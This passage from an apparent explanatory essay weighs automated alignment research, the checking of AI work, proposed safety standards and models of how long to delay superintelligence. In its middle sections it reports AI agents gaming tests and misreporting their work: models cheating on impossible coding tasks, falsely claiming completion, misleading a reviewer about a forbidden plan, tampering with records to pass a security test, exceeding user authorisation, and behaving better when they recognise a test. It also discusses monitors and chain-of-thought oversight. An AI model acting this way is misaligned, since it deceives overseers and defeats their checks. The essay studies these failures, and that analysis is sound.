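For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety were given up to eight hours each and proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while proposals from six researchers closed an average of 20%. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both improved safety and passed the check on capabilities.

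The comparison favoured the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, which makes it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues take the comparison as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find.

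The experiment also provides little evidence about speed. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, not much less than the eight hours a person could spend on one idea. But the agents were much cheaper. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost roughly $130 for that time, excluding the chips for training, while a researcher paid $150 an hour cost $1,200 for eight hours. A company could therefore afford to run many searches at once, which helps with problems that people can split into independent parts.

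Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, so human guidance may already be unnecessary for this kind of task. But the agents mostly refined published ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of a single known technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only unusual methods, the winning method did much better on power seeking in simulated conversations but worse on sycophancy. If aligning a superintelligence requires a new theoretical idea, agents that are good at improving old ones may not find it.

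A smaller trial came closer to the real plan, in which each generation of AI aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. This is impressive, but Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on an index of general ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

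All ten failures in the study already had names and tests, but a superintelligence might fail in ways that nobody has thought to measure, or too rarely for tests to catch. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They first titled the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", is fairer.

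### Checking work that people can't judge

Irving thinks the real test of the plan will come when models pass human level. People can usually judge and correct the work of models below that level, but models above it will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. A mistaken idea of good behaviour could then pass from one generation to the next without anybody noticing.

This could happen even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis, Irving and colleagues worry about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Capabilities researchers can measure most of what they care about, but alignment researchers can't put a superintelligence in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. They have to study weaker models, honesty tests and signals from inside the model, then judge how much they can infer from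 these about a superintelligence. Experts may disagree about that judgement, and even if they agree, they may be wrong.

Combining the evidence is just as hard. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million if the studies are independent, but 20% if they all rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. An automated programme is more likely to produce studies that share an assumption, because many of its researchers would be copies of the same model with the same blind spots.

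Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch than people's. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people overlook. Agents would also make some errors that no human researcher would. For instance, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents would produce so much research that reviewers would feel pressure to hurry. And the correct solution for a superintelligence might depend on arguments no person can follow. Later experiments would normally expose such errors, but not if the final trial can't be repeated.

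Reviewers already have reason to be concerned about existing models. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. In the August experiment, Anthropic's monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating.

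Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, attributes such behaviour to training. Developers reward work that scores well, which isn't always work that does what they wanted. In his introduction to the lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Wiblin (2026) summarises the argument that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano's example was the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face and tampered with records to get a good mark on a security test.

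An automated alignment researcher with this flaw would be a poor judge of its own results. If it were rewarded for convincing people that the next model was safe, it could earn the reward by solving the problem or by writing a persuasive report without solving it, and the second might be easier if the problem were hard enough.

Developers have two obvious ways to catch this, and both became less reliable in 2026. They can test a model, but models now often recognise a test and may behave better during it. They can also read the model's chain of thought. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating in August because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such plans in its reasoning, but it warns that future models might not. Teams of agents may need closer watching than single agents, since researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams produced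 more effective but less aligned solutions.

Christiano nevertheless expects people to depend on AI reviewers. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow. He calls the available fixes "promising but partial". According to Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, better scoring should help for the next few generations of models, but Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI will find the answer while it is rapidly improving itself. People would then be leaving the most important research to the systems they are least able to check, when they have the least time to check them.

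### Work that people can still check

People can benefit from an AI's work without completely trusting the AI. Finding the factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying them. Much alignment research is also at least partly easier to check than to do. People can rerun an experiment, inspect code, or use software to check every step of a formal proof. They can also guard against possible sabotage by limiting what the AI can access and having a weaker but more trusted model monitor it.

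Mathematics may offer the best opportunity for AI to speed up safety research. Irving's new research organisation, Resolution, plans to have models propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. A proof that a training method must fail would also be valuable, because developers could abandon the method before relying on it. If AI's progress in mathematics in October carries over to safety research, theoretical ideas may come faster, although this had seemed the hardest part of the work to speed up. But a proof's usefulness depends on its assumptions, and people would still have to judge whether those describe a real superintelligence.

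For tasks that nobody can check directly, researchers hope to break a large judgement into smaller ones. In one version, two AIs argue about a claim until a person only has to settle one disputed step. Bowkis and colleagues think this helps as long as each step is easier to judge than the whole. But they don't think anyone has a good way to combine the answers when the uncertainties are connected, as in the example of the ten studies.

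Researchers can test such methods now by giving non-specialists AI help with questions that specialists can answer, and checking whether the non-specialists reach the right answer even when the AI tries to mislead them. Success would be good evidence that people can supervise something that knows more than they do, although the gap between a non-specialist and a specialist may be much smaller than the gap between a specialist and a superintelligence.

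Irving criticizes the plan, but he isn't pessimistic about the problem. In a public debate in August 2026, Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026).

One rough guess is that having AIs do the alignment research would mean a delay of about two years in a typical case, with some chance of a considerably longer one. If 30 years of work at human speed remained when superintelligence became technically possible, AI would have to do about 94% of it 100 times faster to keep the delay to two years. That is plausible if the safe-build requirement is good results on agreed tests, because the agents did that kind of work well in August. If the requirement is that people understand why a superintelligence is safe, AI's share could be closer to half, and the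 delay would be about 15 years.

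## How much delay would a given safety standard impose?

With the same research, the delay is about two years under one of those standards and about 15 under the other. Published proposals differ even more in the evidence they call for and in who decides whether it is good enough.

### A ban until scientists and the public agree

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton joined the call in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026 more than 71,000 people had signed.

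They don't say who would decide whether a consensus exists. Somebody could survey researchers and require, for example, that nine in ten put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster below 1%. In the AI Impacts survey the median answer was 10%, so at least four in ten respondents would have to cut their estimates more than tenfold.

The wording also requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which is a prediction about the builders as well as the method. A reliable alignment technique wouldn't be enough if researchers expected some developer to skip it. Researchers who accept Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about retries might never join the consensus, because the evidence they want can't exist until somebody has built a superintelligence. A broad consensus could form without them if they were few, but not if they were a large part of the field.

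Public buy-in is a separate condition. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' polling found 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. That poll measured support for the ban, and nobody knows how quickly the public would accept lifting it once scientists were satisfied. The safe delay depends on whichever condition takes longer to meet. If scientists agreed after ten years and the public after 25, the delay would be 25 years, and the last 15 would be due to public opinion rather than unfinished safety research.

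This standard could easily produce a gap of decades, provided that everyone obeyed it. It is also possible that nobody would ever meet it.

### A safety case before each training run

Companies prefer a standard they can apply to one model at a time, such as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company conceded that AI developers would struggle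 to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

The company's guidelines give some idea of the evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*, a developer should:

- clean the training tasks so that they don't reward cheating
- track how often the model recognises that it is in a test, and block the run above a set level
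- use checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack the sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment where the model trains, and close any gaps they find
- keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter afterwards
- run a live monitor that alerts a person and pauses the run before a misaligned action does harm

A developer could do all of this without knowing how to align a superintelligence. The evidence concerns whether people can keep one training run under control. OpenAI limited these guidelines to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover how the company or its customers later use the model.

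OpenAI also judges whether its own models meet the standard. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes safety reviews at each stage from research to release. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. A company that sets its own standard can always meet it eventually, though OpenAI will sometimes fail its own models. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to exceed what users had authorised. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz judged that full implementation of the guidelines would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of present practice, but he wasn't sure it would be enough. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027, which might take over some of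 the judging from the company under review.

Such a standard would add a short delay to each generation of models. If six more generations separate today's systems from superintelligence, and the safety case for each adds two months, the total delay is a year. These numbers are invented, but the delay would reach decades only if some safety case kept failing and the company refused to lower the standard.

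### A limit on monthly risk

In the summer of 2026 employees of the frontier companies, eventually more than 1,300 of them by Fist and Khan's count, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project then spent most of a week working out how the government could do this at home. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options:

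- **Pause.** Companies stop improving their frontier models and use all their compute to serve customers.
- **Compute floors.** At least 70% of compute serves outside customers and at least 25% goes to safety research, with the code and results made public.
- **Older research models.** Companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **Risk cap.** Independent assessors estimate the risk each company is running, and the government sets a maximum, such as 1% existential risk per company per month.

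If companies publish the research they do with their safety compute, the regulator does not have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. A company that used this compute to make its models stronger would pay for all of the research but share the benefit with its competitors.

The first three options restrict what companies do without testing whether the result is safe. Under these options, the regulator chooses the amount of delay more or less directly. Only the risk cap is a safety standard, and the group considers it the best option if the government can run it competently.

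Under the cap, several outside organisations would have the same access as employees and would forecast each company's risk for the coming period. These organisations would have to forecast the risk because nobody can audit an irreversible disaster afterwards. The government would take a weighted average of their forecasts. A company could lower its estimated risk by using algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, or by planning for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected.

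Assessors would have little earlier work to draw on, since METR's existing risk report gives no numerical estimates. Companies would also press assessors to find their models safe. Assessors would have to agree on what counts as a takeover. They might count one as soon as a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or only once a billion people are dead, by which time no government could intervene.

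The group derives its 1% from an example that starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. The group supposes that companies going at full speed would need another 18 months to reach AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. A risk cap might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Split among three companies, that is roughly 1% a month each. This figure is about right if the 40% is spread over 18 months, which gives 0.9%, but a year of delay would extend the period to 30 months and lower the figure to about 0.6%.

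So the group bases the cap on how much time the United States can spare, and derives the acceptable risk from that. Companies could probably meet the cap, because the group sets it at a level it thinks they can achieve and would consider relaxing it if China sped up. The group admits that the cap, 1% a month, is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The cap allows about 14,000 times as much risk per hour, and the disaster would be far worse.

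A monthly cap is also a poor standard for a long wait. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for ten years, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 97%. Waiting that long makes sense only if the research pushes the risk well below the cap.

### A model with a ceiling and a deadline

How quickly safety research can do this is the subject of a paper by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. In November 2026, Gan, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asked whether a regulator could promise to limit both the monthly danger and the length of the delay. The model covers the same stretch as the AI Futures Project's example, from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top experts. A company divides its compute among three uses:

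- Customers get 45% at full speed.
- Capability research gets 50%. Stronger models do research faster, so progress accelerates, and the second half of the climb in capability takes only the last three of the 18 months.
- Safety research gets 5%. It builds a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous.

Total compute doubles every six months whatever the company does.

The danger has two sources. State hazard is the danger of running a model of a given capability, and it accumulates with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability rises and not on how fast. A company that slows down takes the same steps but spends more months running dangerous models. Slowing down steadily while learning nothing therefore increases the total risk. Gan combines the two sources as follows:

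*hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)*

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and every 0.69 added to it halves the hazard. The productivity of safety research is how fast *S* grows for a given share of compute. Learning speeds up less than proportionally as safety's share of compute rises, because Gan assumes that half of the normal learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest grows with the square root of that share. Moving all compute into safety research multiplies its share by 20 but the speed of learning by only 2.74.

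The regulator promises to cap the monthly hazard and to delay each level of capability by no more than 12 months compared with full-speed development. Gan takes the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if American frontier development halted. With this limit on delay, development may last at most 30 months.

Gan estimates the productivity of safety research from the group's guess that a risk cap would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start and solves for the productivity that produces the 40%. At this fitted productivity, one month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

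The minimum time for the research then follows in a few steps:

1. With no safety knowledge at all, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a catastrophe after about 11 days on average.
2. The ceiling is 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The final model exceeds it 57 times over.
3. Cutting a hazard by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings, because 2 to the power of 5.8 is about 57.
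4. With all compute in safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so 5.8 of them take about 17 months.
5. That fits within the limit of 30 months, unless productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value.

If productivity might be lower than that, the regulator can't guarantee both promises under any policy. But 17 months is a minimum, because a company that puts all its compute into safety research makes no progress in capability, and because step 2 leaves out the step hazard.

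### Learning first, then developing

Gan's policy for keeping both promises takes advantage of growing compute. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research and doesn't improve its models. By then it has four times as much compute, so it can follow the original 18-month development schedule using 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. The other 87.5% goes to safety research. Each level of capability arrives a year late, and the final model arrives in month 30.

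This works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At the fitted value, the chance of catastrophe is 2%, compared with 75% at full speed. At 0.69 of the fitted value, it is 8%. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value, Gan has neither found a policy that works nor shown that none exists. The company's customers receive nothing for the whole 30 months, which reduces the value of five years of service by 13%.

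A regulator with strong enough evidence to rule out productivity below the fitted value could require the company to learn for only 7.5 months and let it keep serving customers during development. The loss would fall to 4.1% of five years of service, but the chance of catastrophe at the fitted value would rise from 2% to 8%. If the fitted productivity is right, a cap somewhat looser than the AI Futures Project's 1% would therefore mean a delay of between seven months and a year.

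A year of delay can reduce the risk of catastrophe by very different amounts, depending on the rule that imposes it. Gan set each of the following rules to cause a year of delay, except for the safety floor, which takes compute from customers and causes no delay. The figures show how many percentage points each rule cuts from the 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Rule | Fall in risk at the fitted productivity | Fall in risk at a quarter of it |
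|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 58.6 | 15.3 |
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety research | 54.8 | 20.8 |
| Safety floor, no delay | 29.1 | 7.4 |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| Ceiling, slowing down only when necessary | 10.5 | 24.5-point rise |
| Older research models | 6.8 | 12.1-point rise |

The ceiling does badly here because the company develops at full speed until it reaches the limit, in about month 13 at the fitted productivity. It then has to learn while running models that are already dangerous, and it spends well over a year at the maximum hazard the rule allows. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, the delay stays within a year only if the regulator sets a much looser ceiling, and the many months at that higher hazard are more dangerous in total than development at full speed. The learn-first policy keeps the hazard within the original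 ceiling of 0.049 a month, and far below it most of the time.

The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing late, when smarter AIs can help with the safety work, and Amodei similarly thinks that early models were poor subjects for research. Gan finds that an early pause is best if knowledge carries over fully to later models, even if research becomes three times as productive over the period. If research speeds up that much and half the knowledge is lost along the way, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is month 9. Starting then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for starting immediately, so getting the timing slightly wrong makes little difference. Waiting until the last few months is much worse, because the models are by then too dangerous to hold at that level while people study them.

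### How weak would safety research have to be for a gap of decades?

Gan's formula for the minimum time also works for stricter ceilings and less productive research. Gan reports only the first time in the table, the 17 months above, and the others are calculated from the formula. All the times are measured from the Automated Coder, so subtracting the 1.5 years that development takes at full speed gives the minimum delay.

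| Ceiling for all companies together | Fitted productivity | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's, 0.049 a month | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 14 years |
| Ten times stricter | 2.2 years | 4.5 years | 22 years |
| A hundred times stricter | 3.1 years | 6.1 years | 31 years |
| One in a billion per hour, as in aviation | 5.4 years | 11 years | 54 years |

In this model, disagreement about how strict to be matters much less than disagreement about how productive the research is. At the fitted productivity, making the risk ceiling ten times stricter adds only ten months, because each halving of the risk takes the same time. If the research were ten times less productive, meeting any given standard would take ten times as long. Even an aviation-grade standard would take under six years at the fitted productivity, while a very lax standard would take 14 years at a tenth of that productivity.

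With Gan's own ceiling, the total reaches 20 years only if safety research productivity is about a fourteenth of the fitted value. A year of safety research at the usual share of compute would then remove about 7% of all later hazard, compared with 64% at the fitted value. Anyone who expects decades of delay from a standard this loose should therefore believe that a year of today's kind of effort hardly reduces the danger. That belief isn't absurd, and MIRI's researchers probably hold something like it.

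The actual delay would be longer than the minimum because companies must also develop the models. In Gan's simulation of a company that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling, the delay is 33 months at half the fitted productivity and 76 months at a quarter. If that trend continued, productivity would have to be about a twelfth of the fitted value for the delay to reach 20 years.

Two changes to the assumptions shorten these times. The arithmetic holds the models' underlying danger fixed, so assuming very weak safety research also implies that full speed almost certainly leads to catastrophe. If full speed still carries a 75% risk, a tenth of the fitted productivity gives a minimum of about nine years, not 14. The second change, which matters more, is to let research speed up as the amount of compute grows. Gan assumes that learning depends on safety's *share* of compute, so a company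 with a hundred times more chips learns no faster. Gan considers the alternative in an appendix, and with the parameters used there, a tenth of the fitted productivity gives a minimum of less than four years. Compute can't keep doubling every six months for decades, but this result requires only a few years of such growth.

If the work has to happen in sequence, though, extra chips help little and the longer times in the table are more realistic.

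Gan's model assumes that safety knowledge accumulates smoothly, with each month of work removing a similar fraction of the danger. It leaves out the possibility that research depends on one missing idea, and so removes almost none of the danger for 20 years and then most of it in a month. Yudkowsky and Soares would also object to the smoothness assumption, because they doubt that lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. Gan also stops counting the danger once AI dominates the top experts, assuming that such an AI, if still under control, can help align its successors. Superintelligence in the stronger sense would come later and might need more halvings of the danger.

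The inputs to these estimates are judgements. The AI Futures Project offered the 75%, the 40% and the 18 months "for the sake of example", and the fitted productivity also depends on Gan's decision to treat a risk cap as a pause at the start. Some results hold under other inputs. If the risk at full speed is only 5%, the required productivity is still 0.57 of the fitted value, provided that the regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion and the pause still removes the same share of the danger. But nobody has measured the productivity itself. Anthropic's experiment with ten known failures produced test scores, and nobody knows how to convert those into a lower chance of catastrophe per month.

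Gan doesn't model the rival either, except as the 12-month deadline, so the rival can't speed up, slow down or steal anything. If the deadline were ten years instead of one, the minimum research productivity would fall from 0.57 of the fitted value to about an eighth.

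## How long would waiting be worth its costs?

Gan's deadline reflects the danger that a rival catches up, but waiting would do harm even without a rival. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. It might also protect people from war and engineered pandemics. Each further year of delay is therefore justified only if it lowers the risk from superintelligence by enough to outweigh the harm of waiting.

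In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to work out when delaying superintelligence would stop being worthwhile. He asks which launch date is best for people alive today, and leaves the "impersonal" view, which also counts everyone who might live later, for future work. He treats the launch as a single event that either succeeds or kills everybody, and he doesn't sharply distinguish AGI from superintelligence.

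### Forty years or 1,400

The simplest version offers two options, launching now and never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Suppose that a successful superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of people would then die each year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

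*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. However, the patient can also wait for a better surgeon, and humanity can wait until the risk is lower. Launching now with a 95% risk of catastrophe may be better than never launching and still much worse than launching in ten years.

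### When to stop waiting

The next version therefore lets safety research reduce the risk over time. A simplified rule, which treats life after a successful launch as endless, captures most of the result. Let *p* be the chance that a launch today would end in catastrophe, *k* the rate at which research reduces *p*, and *m* the background hazard, meaning the yearly chance of dying of something else while waiting.

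1. A person benefits only by surviving until the launch and then surviving the launch itself. The chance of both, for a launch after *t* years, is e^(−mt) × (1 − p).
2. Waiting costs *m* × (1 − *p*) a year. The factor (1 − *p*) is there because somebody who dies waiting misses out only if the launch would have succeeded.
3. Waiting gains *k* × *p* a year, which is how fast the risk falls.
4. The gain starts out larger if the risk is high, and shrinks as the risk falls. It equals the cost when *p* = *m*/(*m* + *k*).

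So the rule is to launch when the risk has fallen to *m*/(*m* + *k*). If the risk starts at *p₀*, above that level, then

*wait = (1/k) × ln(p₀ × (m + k)/m)*

A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a hazard of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. If *k* is 10%, people should launch when the risk falls to 2.5/12.5, or 20%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes about nine years. Bostrom's full formula, which includes the small hazard after launch, gives 9.4 years. The table shows some of his other results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

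| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

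Most of the delays are between a few months and nine years. An early launch is better when research is either very slow or very fast. If research cuts a 50% risk by only 1% a year, a year of waiting lowers it by half a percentage point while one person in 40 dies. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, it falls from 50% to 5% in the first year and to 0.5% in the second, so further waiting can remove little more risk. The longest delays occur when research speed is between these extremes. With a starting risk of 50% and a yearly death rate of 2.5%, the best wait under the simplified rule is never much more than nine years, however fast or slow the research is.

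However, a hazard of 2.5% a year overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it assumes a constant death rate, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. At 2.5% a year, 22% of them would die in the next ten years. The actual figure is 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of a population of eight billion. At that rate about 8% would die in ten years, though the rate will rise as today's population ages. With a hazard of 1%, the rule gives a wait of 17 years if the risk starts at 50%, with launch once the risk has fallen to 9%. That is nearly twice the delay at 2.5%, even counting only the people Bostrom counts.

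### Impatience and caution

People may care less about a year of life the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's formulas make 1,400 years of future life worth about 33 years, and the present 40 worth about 18. Launching now is then better than never launching only if the risk is below about 44%, compared with 97% without discounting. Discounting also lengthens the best delay, in some cases by decades. If the risk starts at 50% and research lowers it by 1% a year, the best policy changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

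Better lives after launch favor an earlier launch. In the same case, if a year after launch is worth twice as much as a year now, launching immediately is again the best choice. This effect is limited, however. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, with the same discounting, even an infinitely good life after launch would justify launching immediately only if the risk were below 34%.

Bostrom then accounts for people's aversion to risk. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, which suggests that they value the first extra decades of life more than later ones. He represents this with a curve fitted to studies of how people trade length of life against health. When he also includes discounting and the better life afterwards, a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year gives a delay of 8.4 years.

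The risk at launch is then still 21%. A starting risk of 99% under the same assumptions also leads to a launch at about 21%, only later. The delays that look most careful in the model therefore end with about a one-in-five chance that everyone dies. A launch at that risk would fail almost any proposed safe-build requirement, including the scientific consensus that the Future of Life Institute wants. Someone can accept the whole calculation and still conclude that the length of existing people's lives is too narrow a goal.

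### A pause after the breakthrough

The discussion so far has assumed that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects the rate to vary, because researchers cannot study the decisive system until it exists. He calls the years before then Phase 1 and any deliberate pause afterwards Phase 2. At the start of Phase 2, researchers could examine the system, test it in confinement and use its abilities to speed up their work. Progress should therefore be rapid at first, then slow as they run out of easier problems.

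One of his scenarios starts with the system already available. The last column follows from his rates.

| Stage of the pause | Yearly fall in risk | A starting risk of 50% falls to |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Next year | 25% | 26% |
| Next five years | 5% | 20% |
| Afterwards | 2% | Below 20%, slowly |

In this scenario the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends at the end of a stage, when research slows. *k* then falls and the acceptable risk *m*/(*m* + *k*) rises sharply, often to a level that the system already meets.

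If progress is this uneven, the years before the breakthrough are a poor time to wait. Suppose Phase 1 would normally last ten years, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. The best policy in the model, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to skip those ten years if possible, pause for 1.3 years once the system exists, and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

The stages and their rates are assumptions, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. The advice to hurry and then pause also assumes that a finished system is safe to keep while people study it. In Gan's model it isn't safe, so a very late pause does badly. Bostrom does consider that AI just below this level might make the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading biological weapons. When he doubles the death rate from the start of Phase 2, the best pause for a starting risk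 of 80% falls from 6.3 years to 2.6.

Better medicine would have the opposite effect. If people stopped ageing before the launch, so that their risk of dying was already as low as it would be afterwards, the best pause in the same case would be 18 years. Halving the discount rate to 1.5% would lengthen that to 34 years. A pause of decades could therefore suit even people who care only about their own lifespans, provided that doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom thinks such progress is more plausible if AGI is several decades away, because large reductions in mortality need long clinical trials and then wide access to the treatment.

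Some of these pauses might not count towards the gap. Developers postpone the arrival of superintelligence if they have the capability but stop before scaling it up that far. If they build a superintelligence and study it in confinement, it has already arrived, and they are postponing only its release.

### Tests that decide the date

Nobody will know the starting risk in advance, so Bostrom supposes it is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they cut the risk by another 20%. A system's chance of failing a test equals its current risk. After each result, the people in charge update their estimate of the risk and choose whether to launch or keep working.

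The average risk across the seven possibilities is 50%. By Bayes' rule, passing one such test on the first day would lower the estimate to about 20%, and failing it would raise the estimate to about 80%. A series of passes therefore justifies an early launch, and repeated failures justify waiting. The best plan is to decide when to launch as test results come in, rather than fix a date in advance.

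*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* estimates that, in the scenario that starts with the system available, tests lengthen the average pause from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lower the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. If research in the five-year stage cuts the risk by 10% a year instead of 5%, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk at launch rises slightly from 15% to 17%. Both changes are improvements in the model, because people launch sooner when the system looks safe and later when it doesn't.

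A safe-build requirement is a policy of this kind, since it makes the date depend on evidence. But Bostrom's model makes two assumptions about tests that may not hold in practice. The first is that a dangerous system fails them in proportion to its danger, whereas a real AI system that recognises a test may behave well until the test ends. The second is that the people in charge act on the results. Bostrom stresses that the tests are worth little if decision-makers are unwilling or unable to respond to them.

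### Whose future counts?

The best launch date differs among people alive today. Those who are old or ill may not survive a long wait, and those who are poor or miserable have less to lose, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay further. The best delay would be considerably longer on the view that dying before about seventy is bad but living much longer adds little. Bostrom rejects this view, suspecting that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

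Counting future generations makes a much larger difference. If the goal is for humanity to survive and flourish, a death from cancer is still a tragedy but doesn't prevent that. The background hazard *m* then covers only events that would destroy humanity while it waited, such as a sufficiently bad engineered pandemic. If that hazard is 0.1% a year, or about 10% a century, and *k* is again 10%, the same rule gives an acceptable risk of about 1% instead of 20%. Waiting for the risk to fall from 50% to that level takes 39 years instead of nine.

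The table gives the wait from a starting risk of 50% under the simplified rule. It uses three hazards: Bostrom's figure for ordinary mortality, a more realistic death rate for the next two decades, and extinction from other causes.

| Rate at which risk falls (*k*) | *m* = 2.5% | *m* = 1% | *m* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | Launch now | 20 years | 118 years |
| 5% a year | 8 years | 22 years | 65 years |
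| 10% a year | 9 years | 17 years | 39 years |
| 50% a year | 5 years | 6 years | 11 years |

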